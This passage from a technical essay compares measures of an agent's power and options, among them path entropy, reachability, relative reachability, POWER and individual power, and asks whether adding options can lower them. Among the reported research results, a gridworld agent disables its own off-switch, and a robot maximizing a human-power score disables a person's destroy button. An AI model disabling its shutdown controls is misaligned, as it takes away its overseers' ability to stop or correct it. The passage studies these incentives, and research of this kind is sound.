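and its value there is log₂(2^(H_old) + 2^(H_new)), which always exceeds H_old. In the corridor, this gives ε = 1/9 and an entropy of log₂ 9. The random walker's loss comes entirely from using 1/2 instead of 1/9.

In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) build a theory of behaviour on maximizing path entropy. According to their *maximum occupancy principle*, agents try to occupy as much of the space of future actions and states as they can, and seek food or safety only as a means to keep moving. They argue for path entropy because it is the only measure of occupancy that meets three conditions: rarer paths count for more, the measure varies smoothly with probability, and the occupancy of a path is the sum of the occupancies of its parts.

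The value of a policy π is the discounted sum

V_π(s) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ))].

The first entropy measures how variable the agent's choice of action is, and the second measures how random the environment's response is. The weights α > 0 and β ≥ 0 set their relative importance. A state's score is V\*(s), the highest value that any policy achieves from that state.

This score cannot fall when the agent gains an action and each old action keeps its effects because, as with empowerment, the agent can give the new action probability zero and keep the old score.

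The equation for V\* shows that the score in fact rises:

V\*(s) = α ln Σₐ exp[(β H(S′|s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a)V\*(s′))/α].

The inner sum runs over the possible next states s′. The formula is a log-sum-exp, one of the non-idempotent aggregation rules, with one positive term for each action. Even a dead end where the agent can only stay, whose future entropy is 0, adds a term of 1. The best policy takes each action with probability proportional to its term, so the agent seldom enters a dead end when other actions lead to much higher future entropy.

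With α = 1, β = 0 and γ close to 1, the corridor again scores 3 bits before the edit and 3.17 after. With γ = 0.9, the edit raises the score from 2.7 bits to about 2.91, and the best policy goes to d with probability 0.133. The optimal mix for Ji and colleagues' version of empowerment gives d the same probability.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared an entropy-maximizing agent with a random walker in a grid of four rooms, each with food in one corner. Each step used one unit of energy, and an agent with no energy could not move. The entropy-maximizing agent stored energy, entered all four rooms and went almost straight to the food when its energy was low. The random walker died before exploring much of the grid. In open space without such constraints, the two behave alike.

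The guarantee requires the agent to keep its old actions as well as its old options. Suppose s has eight duplicate actions leading to the hub, while each room and d has a single action. With β = 0 and γ close to 1, the score counts action sequences, and the 8 × 8 = 64 sequences give 6 bits. Redirecting one duplicate to d raises the number of options from eight to nine but lowers the number of sequences to 7 × 8 + 1 = 57 and the score to 5.83 bits. The inclusion requirement applies to this edit, so the score violates it. Counting only distinct state sequences avoids the problem in the corridor, where their number rises from eight to nine.

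If β is positive, the score also rewards random events outside the agent's control. Let α = β = 1, and compare an agent that can choose between two dead ends with one whose only action tosses a fair coin between them. Both score 1 bit, but the first agent has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 0. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this preference by making one of the four rooms noisy, so that an agent inside it moved at random whatever action it chose. Agents with a larger β spent more time there, while agents with a larger γ spent less because they could not reliably get food from it.

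Researchers often measure the entropy of a policy relative to a default policy. If the default is uniform, this removes the effect of options altogether. Each step then contributes H(A|s) − ln |A(s)| instead of H(A|s), where |A(s)| is the number of available actions. With β = 0 and no external reward, the best score is 0 in every state, and the agent achieves it by always choosing uniformly among its actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues reject this version because it produces a random walker that does nothing to avoid absorbing states.

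### The maximal-entropy random walk

Physicists arrived at a similar pair of scores by studying particles that hop between the nodes of a network. *Localization of maximal entropy random walk* (Burda, Duda and colleagues, 2008) compares the usual random walk, which picks each neighbouring node with equal probability, with a walk that makes all paths of the same length between the same end points equally likely. The usual walk maximizes entropy locally, while the second walk maximizes it globally (Burda, Duda and colleagues, 2010, *The various facets of random walk entropy*).

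Represent the network by a matrix A, with A_ij = 1 if nodes i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Let λ be its largest eigenvalue and ψ the corresponding eigenvector, whose entries are all positive. The maximal-entropy walk moves from i to j with probability

P_ij = (A_ij/λ)(ψ_j/ψ_i).

The entry ψ_j measures how many long paths start at j relative to other nodes. The walker therefore favours neighbours with many continuations, much as Mann and Garnett's agent favours the door with four options behind it.

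Both walks have an *entropy rate*, the average entropy per step in the long run. If node i has k_i neighbours, the usual walk's rate is Σ k_i log₂ k_i / Σ k_i, the average of log₂ k_i weighted by k_i. The maximal-entropy walk's rate is log₂ λ. Burda and colleagues show that the logarithm of the number of paths grows with path length at this same rate, and that no random process on the network can exceed it.

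Adding a link cannot lower log₂ λ, the entropy rate of the maximal-entropy walk, because every old path remains, but it can lower the rate of the usual random walk. In a network of five nodes all connected to one another, each node has four neighbours, so both walks have a rate of 2 bits per step. Attaching a sixth node to just one of the five lowers the usual walk's rate to about 1.982 bits and raises the maximal-entropy walk's rate to about 2.018 bits.

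The threshold for path entropy reappears here. In any network where every node has k neighbours, attaching one such side room lowers the usual walk's rate exactly when

(k + 1) log₂(k + 1) − k log₂ k < 2 log₂ k.

The left-hand side is the earlier threshold for k old actions. The right-hand side is the entropy the walker would otherwise have produced in the two steps it takes to enter and leave the side room. The inequality holds for every k ≥ 4.

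The two walks can also differ greatly in where they spend their time. Burda and colleagues randomly removed a small share of the links from a large square grid. The usual walker visits a node with a missing link three quarters as often as an intact one. On a large enough grid, the maximal-entropy walker ends up confined to the largest roughly circular region without missing links, however small the share removed.

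An entropy rate describes the whole network, so by itself it cannot be used to score individual states. We can instead score a state by the logarithm of the number of n-step paths that start there. Burda and colleagues show that for large n the logarithm of the number of n-step paths between two nodes a and b is approximately n ln λ + ln(ψ_aψ_b), unless the network splits into two groups with links only between them. The starting node therefore affects only a term that does not grow with n. In the network with the side room, an agent that starts in that room is about 2.02 bits behind one that starts at the adjoining node, whether the horizon is a hundred steps or a million. The gap remains because the agent's first move is forced, which leaves it one step behind.

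## Reachability averaged over states

Random-walk scores and path entropy depend on which way the agent happens to go. A score can avoid this, still without using rewards, by recording how soon the agent could get to each state if it tried. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the *reachability* of state y from state x as

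R(x;y) = max over π of E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps policy π takes to get from x to y. The power γᴺ counts as 0 if the agent never arrives, and R(y;y) is 1. If every move succeeds, R(x;y) is γ raised to the length of the shortest route. With γ = 0.9, a room two steps away has a reachability of 0.81.

The *equal-weight score* of s is the mean reachability over all states in the environment:

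score(s) = (1/|S|) Σₓ R(s;x),

where |S| is the number of states. This is the probability of success for an agent that receives a target state at random, heads straight for it and breaks down with probability 1 − γ at each step. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) uses the same weighting to give an agent an extra reward for staying able to carry out later tasks. Each possible task is to reach one particular state, and each has probability 1/|S|.

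Every term in the sum is a maximum. When the agent gains an action that leads to an existing state and the old actions keep their effects, no term can fall, by the lemma about maxima. |S| does not change, so the score cannot fall. In the corridor example, where d exists from the start, opening the way to d raises the score of s from 8.38/11 to 9.28/11, or from about 0.762 to 0.844.

### New states and the mean

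When a new branch adds states, the factor 1/|S| shrinks, which can lower the mean reachability. The corridor without d has ten states. From s, reachability is 1 for s itself, 0.9 for the hub, and 0.81 for each of the eight rooms. The sum is 1 + 0.9 + 8 × 0.81 = 8.38, so the mean is 0.838.

Adding the five-cell blind corridor, which lowered POWER when one randomly chosen state held all the reward, also lowers the mean reachability, to 0.804. The new cells have reachabilities of 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 0.6561 and about 0.590, so the sum rises to 12.07, but it is now divided by fifteen states instead of ten. The agent can still reach each of the ten old states as quickly as before.

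Suppose the old mean is m over n states, and the k new states have a mean reachability of u. If the new branch offers no shortcut to an old state, the new mean is

(nm + ku)/(n + k),

which is lower than m exactly when u < m. The five cells average 0.737, below the old mean of 0.838. A blind corridor with one or two cells would raise the score, and one with three or more lowers it. If the branch does contain shortcuts, the mean over the old states rises to some m′, and the score falls exactly when k(m − u) > n(m′ − m).

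The five-cell blind corridor lowers the mean at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. For γ close to 1, γᵗ is approximately 1 − (1 − γ)t, so the mean is approximately 1 minus (1 − γ) times the average distance to a state. The corridor increases this distance from 1.7 steps to 2.13. It also increases the number of states within two steps of s from ten to twelve. Salge and colleagues point out that in a maze, n-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states at distance n or less, and they leave open how empowerment relates to average distance. In this example, the corridor increases two-step empowerment even though the average state is farther away.

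Without discounting, R(x;y) is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from x to y. If every move succeeds, the score of s is the share of states it can reach, k out of n. Adding another state that s can reach changes this share to (k + 1)/(n + 1), which is at least k/n because k is at most n. A branch can be added one state at a time, so it never lowers the score of the state that gains it. In the corridor, s can reach all ten states before the edit and all fifteen afterward, so it scores 1 both times.

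This argument fails if chance decides where the new branch leads. Suppose the new exit leads to one of two new dead ends, each with probability 1/2. The reachabilities from s then add up to 10 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 11 over twelve states, and the score falls from 1 to 0.917.

Other states' scores can fall even if every move succeeds. The hub can reach itself and the eight rooms, which is nine of the ten original states. Adding the single dead end d as a new state next to s lowers the hub's score from 9/10 to 9/11, although its option set has not changed. The inclusion requirement applies in both directions when two option sets are equal, so the hub's score should have stayed the same.

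### Arrival by random walk

A second version of the score replaces the best policy with a random walk. The reachability of x from s is then the probability that an agent choosing uniformly among its actions ever reaches x, which is this agent's undiscounted value for the goal of reaching x once.

In the ten-state corridor, the walker is certain to visit s and the hub, and it enters each room with probability 1/8. The sum is 1 + 1 + 8 × 1/8 = 3, and the mean is 0.30. After someone adds d, the walker goes to the hub half the time, and the reachability of each room drops to 1/16. The new sum is

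1 + 1/2 + 8 × 1/16 + 1/2 = 2.5,

and the mean is 2.5/11, or about 0.227. Dividing by the number of states is not the only problem here, because the sum falls too. It would fall in the same way if d had existed from the start.

The sum of the arrival probabilities equals the expected number of different states the walker visits. Before the edit, the walker always visits three states: s, the hub and a room. Afterward, half of all walks visit only s and d. If the walker never returns to s, the sum falls exactly when the new branch takes it through fewer different states than the old branches do on average. The blind corridor of five cells takes it through more, so half the walks visit three states, half visit six, and the sum rises to 4.5. The mean stays at 4.5/15 = 0.30. With the best policy, adding d as a new state raises the mean to 0.844, while adding the five cells lowers it.

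The losses can be larger if the walker does return. Suppose eight rooms open directly off s and each leads back to it. The walker eventually visits all nine states, so the sum is 9. Now suppose s gains a ninth exit, to a trap the walker cannot leave. The walker is equally likely to reach the trap or any given room first, so it visits each room with probability 1/2, and the sum falls to 1 + 8 × 1/2 + 1 = 6. The walker takes the new exit on only one in nine visits to s, but it keeps returning to s until it does.

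### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues average over states to limit side effects. Like attainable utility preservation, which has the same goal, their method subtracts a penalty, scaled by a factor β, from the agent's reward. The penalty compares the agent's current state s with a *baseline* state b, such as the state the environment would be in if the agent had done nothing.

A simple penalty is 1 − R(s;b), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), keeping the initial state reachable limits how much optimal value an agent can lose, but irreversible events often make it impossible to keep that state reachable. The simple penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. If the agent breaks one of a hundred vases, breaking the other ninety-nine adds no further penalty.

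*Relative reachability* instead adds up the losses over all states:

d(s;b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(b;x) − R(s;x), 0).

In a small example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent can break either of two vases and cannot mend them. Each vase is intact or broken, so there are four states. Breaking the first vase makes the two states in which it is intact unreachable, so without discounting the penalty relative to doing nothing is 1/2. With a discount factor γ, the penalty is (1 + γ)/4.

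The factor 1/|S| affects how the penalty compares with the task reward, but it cannot change which of two actions has the larger penalty, because both states in the comparison belong to the same environment. Suppose that breaking the vase saves time worth 1 unit of reward, and that β = 3. The scaled penalty is 3 × 2/4 = 1.5, so the agent walks around the vase. If the designer adds four states to the model that the agent can never reach, the penalty falls to 3 × 2/8 = 0.75, and the agent breaks the vase. A designer can correct for this by changing β. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β for every penalty in every environment and kept the best.

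Dividing by |S| also has an advantage. Suppose the room contains a light switch that the agent can flip at any time. There are now eight states, and breaking the vase makes four of them unreachable. The penalty is still 1/2, whereas an undivided sum would double from 2 to 4.

The baseline changes the effect of adding an option. Suppose the agent in the ten-state corridor without discounting can also wait at s, and waiting is the baseline. Going to the hub puts only s out of reach, so the penalty is 1/10. If d is added next to s, going to the hub gives up d as well, and the penalty rises to 2/11 even though the hub has the same options as before. This is reasonable for a measure of loss, but it means that the negative of the penalty doesn't measure the agent's power in its current state.

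The formula also prevents gains from cancelling losses, because it sets each negative difference to 0 before adding. Krakovna and colleagues use this point to argue against penalizing lost empowerment. If an agent replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, it may have as much empowerment as before, even though it has made some states unreachable. Subtracting one equal-weight score from another would hide the loss in the same way.

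In gridworld experiments, the results depended on the baseline as well as on the measure:

- With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability led the agent to take sushi off a belt before a person could eat it, because eating it is irreversible.
- With a baseline of never having acted, the discounted version led the agent to rescue a vase from a belt, collect the reward and put the vase back to break.
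- Comparing each action with doing nothing for just that step avoided both problems.

In a test where the agent had to push a box past a corner, relative reachability made it choose the safe route with all three baselines, while the simple penalty failed with all three. In another environment, the agent could disable its off-switch. With the baseline of never having acted, it disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses of reachability, but not when the penalty also covered gains. The researchers add that penalizing gains can stop an agent from making changes people want.

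### Undivided sums and fixed lists

The simplest way to fix the equal-weight score is to drop the division and use Σₓ R(s;x). This works only when reachability assumes the best policy. In that case, adding states cannot lower the old terms, and the new terms are never negative, so the sum respects inclusion. With a random walk, the old terms can fall, as in the example with d.

The sum has no universal upper limit, so a score of 12 may be high in one building and low in another. It also depends on how finely the modeler divides the world into states. Suppose a clock with twelve positions starts when the agent enters room r₁, and each position counts as a separate state. The agent gains no new abilities, but it now passes through twelve states in r₁, with reachabilities of 0.81, 0.729 and so on, and the sum rises from 8.38 to 13.38. The mean falls from 0.838 to 0.637, because there are now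 21 states and the later clock positions take a long time to reach.

Krakovna and colleagues define a variant of reachability for large environments that gives the agent credit for reaching states similar to the target. If all twelve clock states count as identical, each has a reachability of 0.81. This removes the delay, but the room still counts twelve times. Giving each of the twelve states a weight of 1/12 would fix this. They also propose weighting states, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, because people care about some states more than others. Choosing the weights requires someone to decide which differences between states matter.

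A second repair is to fix a list of target states before the edit and average only over those. The weights then stay the same, so the score respects inclusion and remains between 0 and 1. Using a list can also save computation. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* points out that the work of estimating reachability between all pairs of states grows with the square of the number of states, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states for this reason.

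The drawback is that reaching new places adds nothing to the score. With the ten original states as targets, s scores 0.838 before and after the agent gains access to the five cells, and it would score the same if the agent gained access to five thousand. If someone updates the list to include new places, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, if the representatives are r₁ and r₂ before the edit, and r₁ and the last cell of the blind corridor afterward, the score of s drops from 0.81 to about 0.70.

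The original problem returns if the list includes every state in the environment. In the future-task method, for instance, returning to the starting state is one task among |S|, so its weight falls from 1/10 to 1/15 when the environment grows from ten states to fifteen. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes an older method as the special case in which returning is the only task, so its weight is always 1.

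### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a third repair from a list of axioms. They want a measure of human power that an AI system could use as its objective. A goal g is a set of states, and the person attains it by entering any of them. The person's capability C(s,g) is the discounted probability of attaining g from s. It equals 1 if s is already in g, 0 if s is a final state outside g, and otherwise γ times its expected value at the next state. *Individual power* is

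I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s,g)^ζ, summed over the possible goals g, with ζ > 1.

The probabilities come from a model of how the person behaves. If the person always acts optimally, C(s,g) is the reachability of the set g. The calculations below assume optimal behavior.

Four of the axioms together imply that the score is an increasing function of Σ f(C(s,g)) for some increasing function f with f(0) = 0. The score must not depend on how goals are labelled, and it must increase continuously with each capability. A goal that is equally attainable from two states must not affect which of them ranks higher. Adding an unreachable goal must not change the score.

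The other three axioms determine the shape of the formula:

- Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must raise the score, which makes f convex.
- Discounting all capabilities by the same factor must not change any ranking, which makes f a power, C^ζ.
- The power a person has in two independent environments must add up when they act in both, which requires the logarithm.

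Only the axiom about unreachable goals rules out dividing by |S|. The logarithm of the mean of C^ζ satisfies all the other axioms. It adds up across independent environments because both the sums and the numbers of goals multiply. But adding a goal with a capability of 0 lowers it, just as adding d lowers the hub's equal-weight score.

The same axiom implies that new goals cannot lower individual power. Adding a goal as if it were unreachable leaves the score unchanged, and then raising its capability to the true value cannot lower the score. Pitis's derivation of menu monotonicity uses the same two steps, the first of which fails for the arithmetic mean.

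Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, split the formula in a way that shows how it relates to the mean. With N possible goals,

I(s) = log₂ N + log₂(mean of C(s,g)^ζ).

If each state of the corridor is a separate goal, with γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, adding the five cells raises the first term by log₂(15/10), or about 0.58 bits, and lowers the second by about 0.11 bits. Individual power therefore rises from 2.82 to 3.30 bits.

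Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetric. A person who can bring about any of k outcomes with certainty scores log₂ k bits. If chance picks one of the k with equal probability whatever the person does, the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which is −log₂ k for ζ = 2.

The table compares the repairs at s. In the last row, r₁ contains a lamp that randomly turns on or off when the agent enters and then stays that way. The model represents the two outcomes as separate states. Under the fixed list, being in either state counts as reaching r₁.

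| Version of the corridor | Mean | Sum | Mean over the ten original targets | Individual power, each state a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original, ten states | 0.838 | 8.38 | 0.838 | 2.82 bits |
| with new dead end d | 0.844 | 9.28 | 0.838 | 2.98 bits |
| with five-cell blind corridor | 0.804 | 12.07 | 0.838 | 3.30 bits |
| with clock in r₁ | 0.637 | 13.38 | 0.838 | 3.26 bits |
| with random lamp in r₁ | 0.762 | 8.38 | 0.838 | 2.75 bits |

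When each state is a goal, splitting a state can raise or lower individual power. The clock raises it because the agent is sure to see every position. The lamp lowers it because the agent can't reliably aim for either result, and the squares of two capabilities of 0.405 add up to half the square of 0.81. Neither change breaks the inclusion requirement, because describing r₁ in more detail replaces some old options with relabelled ones. But two people who model the same building in different detail can disagree about how much power someone has there.

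In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) reject single states as goals, partly for this reason. They suggest broader goals, for example by dividing the final states into groups. If "be in r₁" is one goal, its capability stays at 0.81 whatever the clock or the lamp does. But their 2026 paper warns that a hand-picked set of goals may distort the score, because some goals come in many more variations than others. As an alternative, it proposes making every state a goal, at least where no two routes lead to the same state. This removes the designer's choice of goals and simplifies the calculation, but it makes the score sensitive to splitting again.

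Redrawing broad goals after an edit can also bring back violations of inclusion. A person who can reach either of two final states with certainty scores 1 bit when each state is its own goal. If the person gains a third final state and the designer groups the first two into one goal, the score stays at 1 bit. If the designer groups all three into one goal, the score drops to 0.

Options that serve no listed goal add nothing to individual power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a robot that decides what a person's actions can affect. It can let the person either flip seven switches that are irrelevant to all four listed goals or bring about any one of those goals. Over three steps, the switches give the person 9 bits of empowerment and the goals give about 3.70. With γ = 1, individual power is 2 bits with the goals but minus infinity with the switches, because every capability is then 0.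 Heitzig and Potham rule this out by requiring every state to belong to some goal, which guarantees a score of at least 0. Leaving the switches out of the listed goals is harmless only if nobody wants to set them, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot told to maximize individual power could manipulate the choice of goals.

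## Choosers who err and other agents who respond

The calculations of individual power so far assumed an agent that always acts optimally, and the proof that an added option does no harm depends on this. In that proof, the agent repeats its old best option after the new one is added and gets the same result. But an agent that makes mistakes may not repeat the old option, because the rule describing its behaviour now gives some probability to the new one. And if other agents react to the new option, the old one may no longer have the same result.

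### Options the agent cannot find

Optimal value assumes that the agent follows the best policy for its goal. Some policy has a person buy the winning ticket in next week's lottery, so someone who wants to be rich scores as if they could win. Turner and colleagues raise this as an objection to their own measure, since it seems wrong to credit people with that power. In a talk published on the forum LessWrong, Alexander Turner, who writes there as TurnTrout, gives a more extreme case. A dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. There is probably some sequence of twitches that would incapacitate anyone who saw it, much as flashing lights can set off an epileptic seizure. Every optimal policy would begin with those twitches, so your average optimal value is still high.

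The remedy is to replace the optimal policy with the one the agent would actually use. Let pol be a function that takes a reward function r and a discount rate and returns a policy, informally the best one the agent knows about. *Suboptimal POWER* is

POWER_pol(s) = E[(1 − γ) · V_pol(s′)], with r drawn from D,

where s′ is the state after the agent's first step and V_pol(s′) is the value, for r, of following the policy pol returned. At γ = 1 the expression stands for a limit. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER.

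Turner and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that has 10^(10^10) actions in every state, a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. From the start, half the actions lead to a left-hand state and half to a right-hand state. On the left, the actions are split evenly between two end states. On the right there are three end states, but only one action leads to the first, one to the second, and all the rest to the third. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will soon learn to reach every end state except the first two on the right, because it will almost certainly never find the single action that leads to each.

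With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, each score is the expected maximum of one, two, three or five draws.

| What the agent knows | Left-hand state | Right-hand state | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| everything except the two rare actions | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| everything | 2/3 | 3/4 | 5/6 |

Ordinary POWER is higher in the right-hand state (3/4) than in the left-hand state (2/3). The order reverses for the agent that cannot find the rare actions, because from the right-hand state it can only end up in the third state.

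This reversal compares two states, so it does not test the inclusion requirement. To test that, we can take a right-hand state where every action leads to the third end state and redirect two of the actions to new places. Ordinary POWER rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The agent that never finds the two actions stays at 1/2, so overlooking an option does not lower the score. More generally, if an agent picks the best of the options it can find, and can still find all the old ones after the edit, the lemma about maxima applies to the findable options just as it does to the full option set.

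New actions can, however, crowd out old ones. TurnTrout suggests modelling limited thinking by making the agent's search stop after a certain time. Suppose an agent can try ten actions before it must settle on one. At first it has two actions, which lead to two different end states, and its score is 2/3. It then gains 98 actions that all lead to a third end state. If it tries ten of the hundred at random, it misses both old actions with probability 0.809, finds exactly one with probability 0.182 and finds both with probability 0.009. Its score is

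0.809 × 1/2 + 0.182 × 2/3 + 0.009 × 3/4 ≈ 0.533,

although ordinary POWER has gone up to 3/4.

The score therefore depends on which policies count as findable, and TurnTrout told a questioner that he had no clean answer yet about which ones do. Another questioner, Daniel Filan, pointed out that a program already trained to play an Atari game is not obviously a function of a goal. Pol requires seeing what the program would do with a different goal, but there is no way to give it one. TurnTrout replied that the decomposition is a conceptual tool at this stage and may be a useful abstraction even where it is not literally true.

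Suboptimal POWER can also rise because the agent has learned something, even if the environment hasn't changed. To test the inclusion requirement, we therefore have to specify how well the agent knows the new action and whether it still knows the old ones as well after the change, which is unnecessary with ordinary POWER.

### The best case for averaging

The lottery objection gives averaging scores a better defence than they have had so far. If the dead end d in the corridor example is a shaft with no ladder, adding an opening into it leaves the optimal value of s unchanged for an agent that wants to be in room r₃. But a newcomer without a map or a light falls in half the time. Anyone deciding whether to cut the opening would want to know this. A maximum over the newcomer's options doesn't reflect this risk, but the random walker's score does, falling from 1/2 to 1/4 in the earlier example.

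An agent that knows nothing about its environment may well act at random, so the random walk is not an arbitrary choice here. In Turner and colleagues' table, the entry for such an agent is exactly a random-walk value averaged over goals. Anyone who accepts suboptimal POWER as a measure of something real therefore accepts an averaging score as one case of it.

The usual reply is that ability and likely behaviour are separate quantities. The newcomer can still walk to the hub, so their ability has not decreased. Their chance of coming to harm has risen from 0 to 1/2, and one can report that separately. Reporting both numbers is also more informative than reporting only the random walker's score. That score would also fall to 1/4 if the shaft stayed closed but the rewards in the hub and every room were halved, so the score alone does not show that there is a trap. With independent and identically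 distributed rewards, opening the shaft does not change the score at all.

This reply works for an agent that could decline the new option and sometimes does not bother. It works less well for an agent that cannot reliably decline it. Take a person whose finger lands on the neighbouring key one time in ten. A keypad has one working key, which opens a door, next to a blank that does nothing however often one hits it. Someone then turns the blank into a key that locks the door for good. A modeller can describe the slips in two ways:

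- As part of the environment. Aiming at the first key used to open the door eventually, and now it may lock it forever. The old visit distribution is gone, F(s) is not a subset of F′(s), and the inclusion requirement does not apply. Optimal value may fall without violating anything.
- As part of the person's behaviour. The policy of pressing only the first key still exists, so the option set has grown. Optimal value stays the same, and a score based on what the person actually does falls and violates the requirement.

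Both descriptions fit the same facts, so the distinction between ability and behaviour does not answer the objection until someone decides which failures count as inability. The lottery suggests testing whether the agent would still fail if it had every reason to succeed. A buyer with everything at stake still cannot pick the winning ticket. A person who wanders into the shaft out of indifference, but would have walked past it if anything important lay in the hub, has not shown a lack of ability. By this test, the trembling finger and the newcomer's ignorance, while it lasts, count as inability and belong in the environment.

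The remaining case for averaging supports modelling the chooser realistically rather than weighting all options equally. The random walker falls into the shaft half the time only because s has two exits. Someone who heads for the hub nine times in ten and otherwise picks an exit at random would fall in one time in twenty.

### Scoring people under a model of their behaviour

Heitzig and Potham build such a model into individual power. In their 2026 paper, the person's capabilities depend on a *goal-conditioned policy*, which gives the probability of each action for each state and goal. Their 2025 paper specifies one such policy, in which the person follows habit with some probability and otherwise chooses by a softmax rule. This is the rule behind the Boltzmann-weighted mean, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues keep the goal-conditioned policy general, and their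 results hold whether or not it is optimal.

Whether an added action lowers this score depends on how often the modelled person takes it when it does not suit their goal. Let C(g) be the old capability for goal g. Suppose the person takes the new action with probability w(g) when pursuing g, and would then attain g with discounted probability v(g). If the old actions keep their relative probabilities, as they do under softmax, and the person does not return to the same state, the new capability is

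C′(g) = (1 − w(g)) · C(g) + w(g) · v(g).

As with that mean, it falls exactly when w(g) is positive and v(g) < C(g). Individual power then falls if these losses outweigh the gains on other goals, that is, if

Σ C′(g)^ζ < Σ C(g)^ζ.

An action that serves none of the goals lowers the score if the person ever takes it by mistake. If they take it 5 per cent of the time whatever their goal, the score falls by ζ log₂(1/0.95), or about 0.15 bits for ζ = 2.

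The corridor shows both gains and losses. The goals are the nine end states (the eight rooms and d), with γ = 1 and ζ = 2. The person heads for their goal, but at each step, with probability ε, picks an exit at random instead. Before the edit, each room has a capability of 1 − 7ε/8. Opening the way to d multiplies each room's capability by 1 − ε/2 and gives d itself a capability of 1 − ε/2.

| Error rate ε | Individual power before, in bits | After adding the exit to d |
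|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.17 |
| 0.1 | 2.74 | 2.79 |
| 0.2 | 2.44 | 2.38 |
| 0.5 | 1.34 | 0.99 |
| 1 | −3.00 | −1.83 |

Adding the new exit raises a careful person's score but lowers it for error rates between about 0.15 and 0.86, such as for someone who errs a fifth of the time. Above that range, the exit raises the score again, because the person can hardly aim for a room but still reaches d about half the time when it is their goal.

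Heitzig and Potham regard one violation of this kind as an advantage. Suppose a person chooses among k actions, each of which attains a different goal with certainty. Under softmax they pick the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), so their individual power is

log₂ k + ζ log₂(e^β/(e^β + k − 1)).

This is largest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). A robot that maximizes the score will therefore offer a menu of limited length, whereas one that maximizes the person's empowerment would offer as many actions as possible. For ζ = 2, adding one more action to k existing ones lowers the score exactly when

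e^β < 1 + √(k(k + 1)).

With β = 2, a person scores 0.63 bits with two options and 1.09 bits with six, the number of options that gives the highest score. With twenty options, they pick the right one only 28 per cent of the time and their score falls to 0.65 bits.

This result holds only if the person cannot ignore part of the menu. Someone who looks only at the first six items of a list of twenty has the same capabilities as with a list of six, so the other fourteen goals add nothing and the score stays at 1.09 bits. Under softmax, every extra item gets some probability, even if the person tries to ignore it. That may be a realistic assumption for a confusing control panel but not for a restaurant menu.

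Modelling human mistakes also explains why a robot might ask for confirmation. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person wants the robot to do either A or B and gives the wrong answer at each step with probability 0.1. If the robot acts on the first command, the person's capability for each goal is 0.891, given a discount factor of 0.99. If the robot waits for the person to confirm the choice, and starts again when the two answers disagree, the capability is 0.964. For a person who never errs, confirmation only adds delay, lowering the capability from 0.99 to about 0.98. A score that assumes optimal behaviour would therefore lead a designer to leave out confirmation, even though it helps people who make mistakes at this rate.

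The same feature is less welcome when a machine uses such a score as its objective. Heitzig and Potham consider a person with one button that pauses a robot and another that destroys it. The robot assumes that the person will press each button with some fixed probability whenever they can, and its objective combines the person's power across the futures it predicts. In some of those futures, the person has destroyed the robot and permanently lost its help. For most parameter values, the robot therefore disables the destroy button, although it usually leaves the pause button working. Having the destroy button could not lower a score based on the best the person could do now, because they don't have to press it. But if a score drops when a person gains an option, a machine that maximizes the score has an incentive to remove that option.

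Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study a related quantity that can fall even when the person makes no mistakes. *Goal revelation* is the mutual information between a person's goal and the path they take, or how much an observer learns about the goal by watching. Suppose a person wants either tea or coffee, each with probability 1/2, and the two drinks are in different rooms. An observer learns 1 bit from their path. If a nearer room opens that serves both, the person goes there in either case, so they get their drink sooner but goal revelation drops to zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the term *aliasing* for cases where different goals lead to the same behaviour. They do not propose goal revelation as an objective.

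### A rival that sees the new option

An agent can choose perfectly and still end up worse off with more options if someone else responds to those options. A short version of the *trust game*, a standard example in game theory, shows how. A rival moves first and can either refuse to deal or trust the agent. If it refuses, both sides get 1. If it trusts the agent, the agent can only share, and both get 2, so the rival chooses to trust.

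Now the agent gains a second action. Once the rival has trusted it, the agent can take everything, which gives it 3 and leaves the rival with 0. A rival that expects the agent to do the best it can for itself will now refuse, which lowers the agent's payoff from 2 to 1. If the rival did not respond to the added action and always trusted the agent, the payoff would rise from 2 to 3.

More generally, suppose the rival trusts with probability q before the edit and q′ afterwards. The agent's payoff changes from 1 + q to 1 + 2q′. The payoff cannot fall if q′ = q. It falls exactly when q′ < q/2, meaning the rival becomes less than half as likely to trust.

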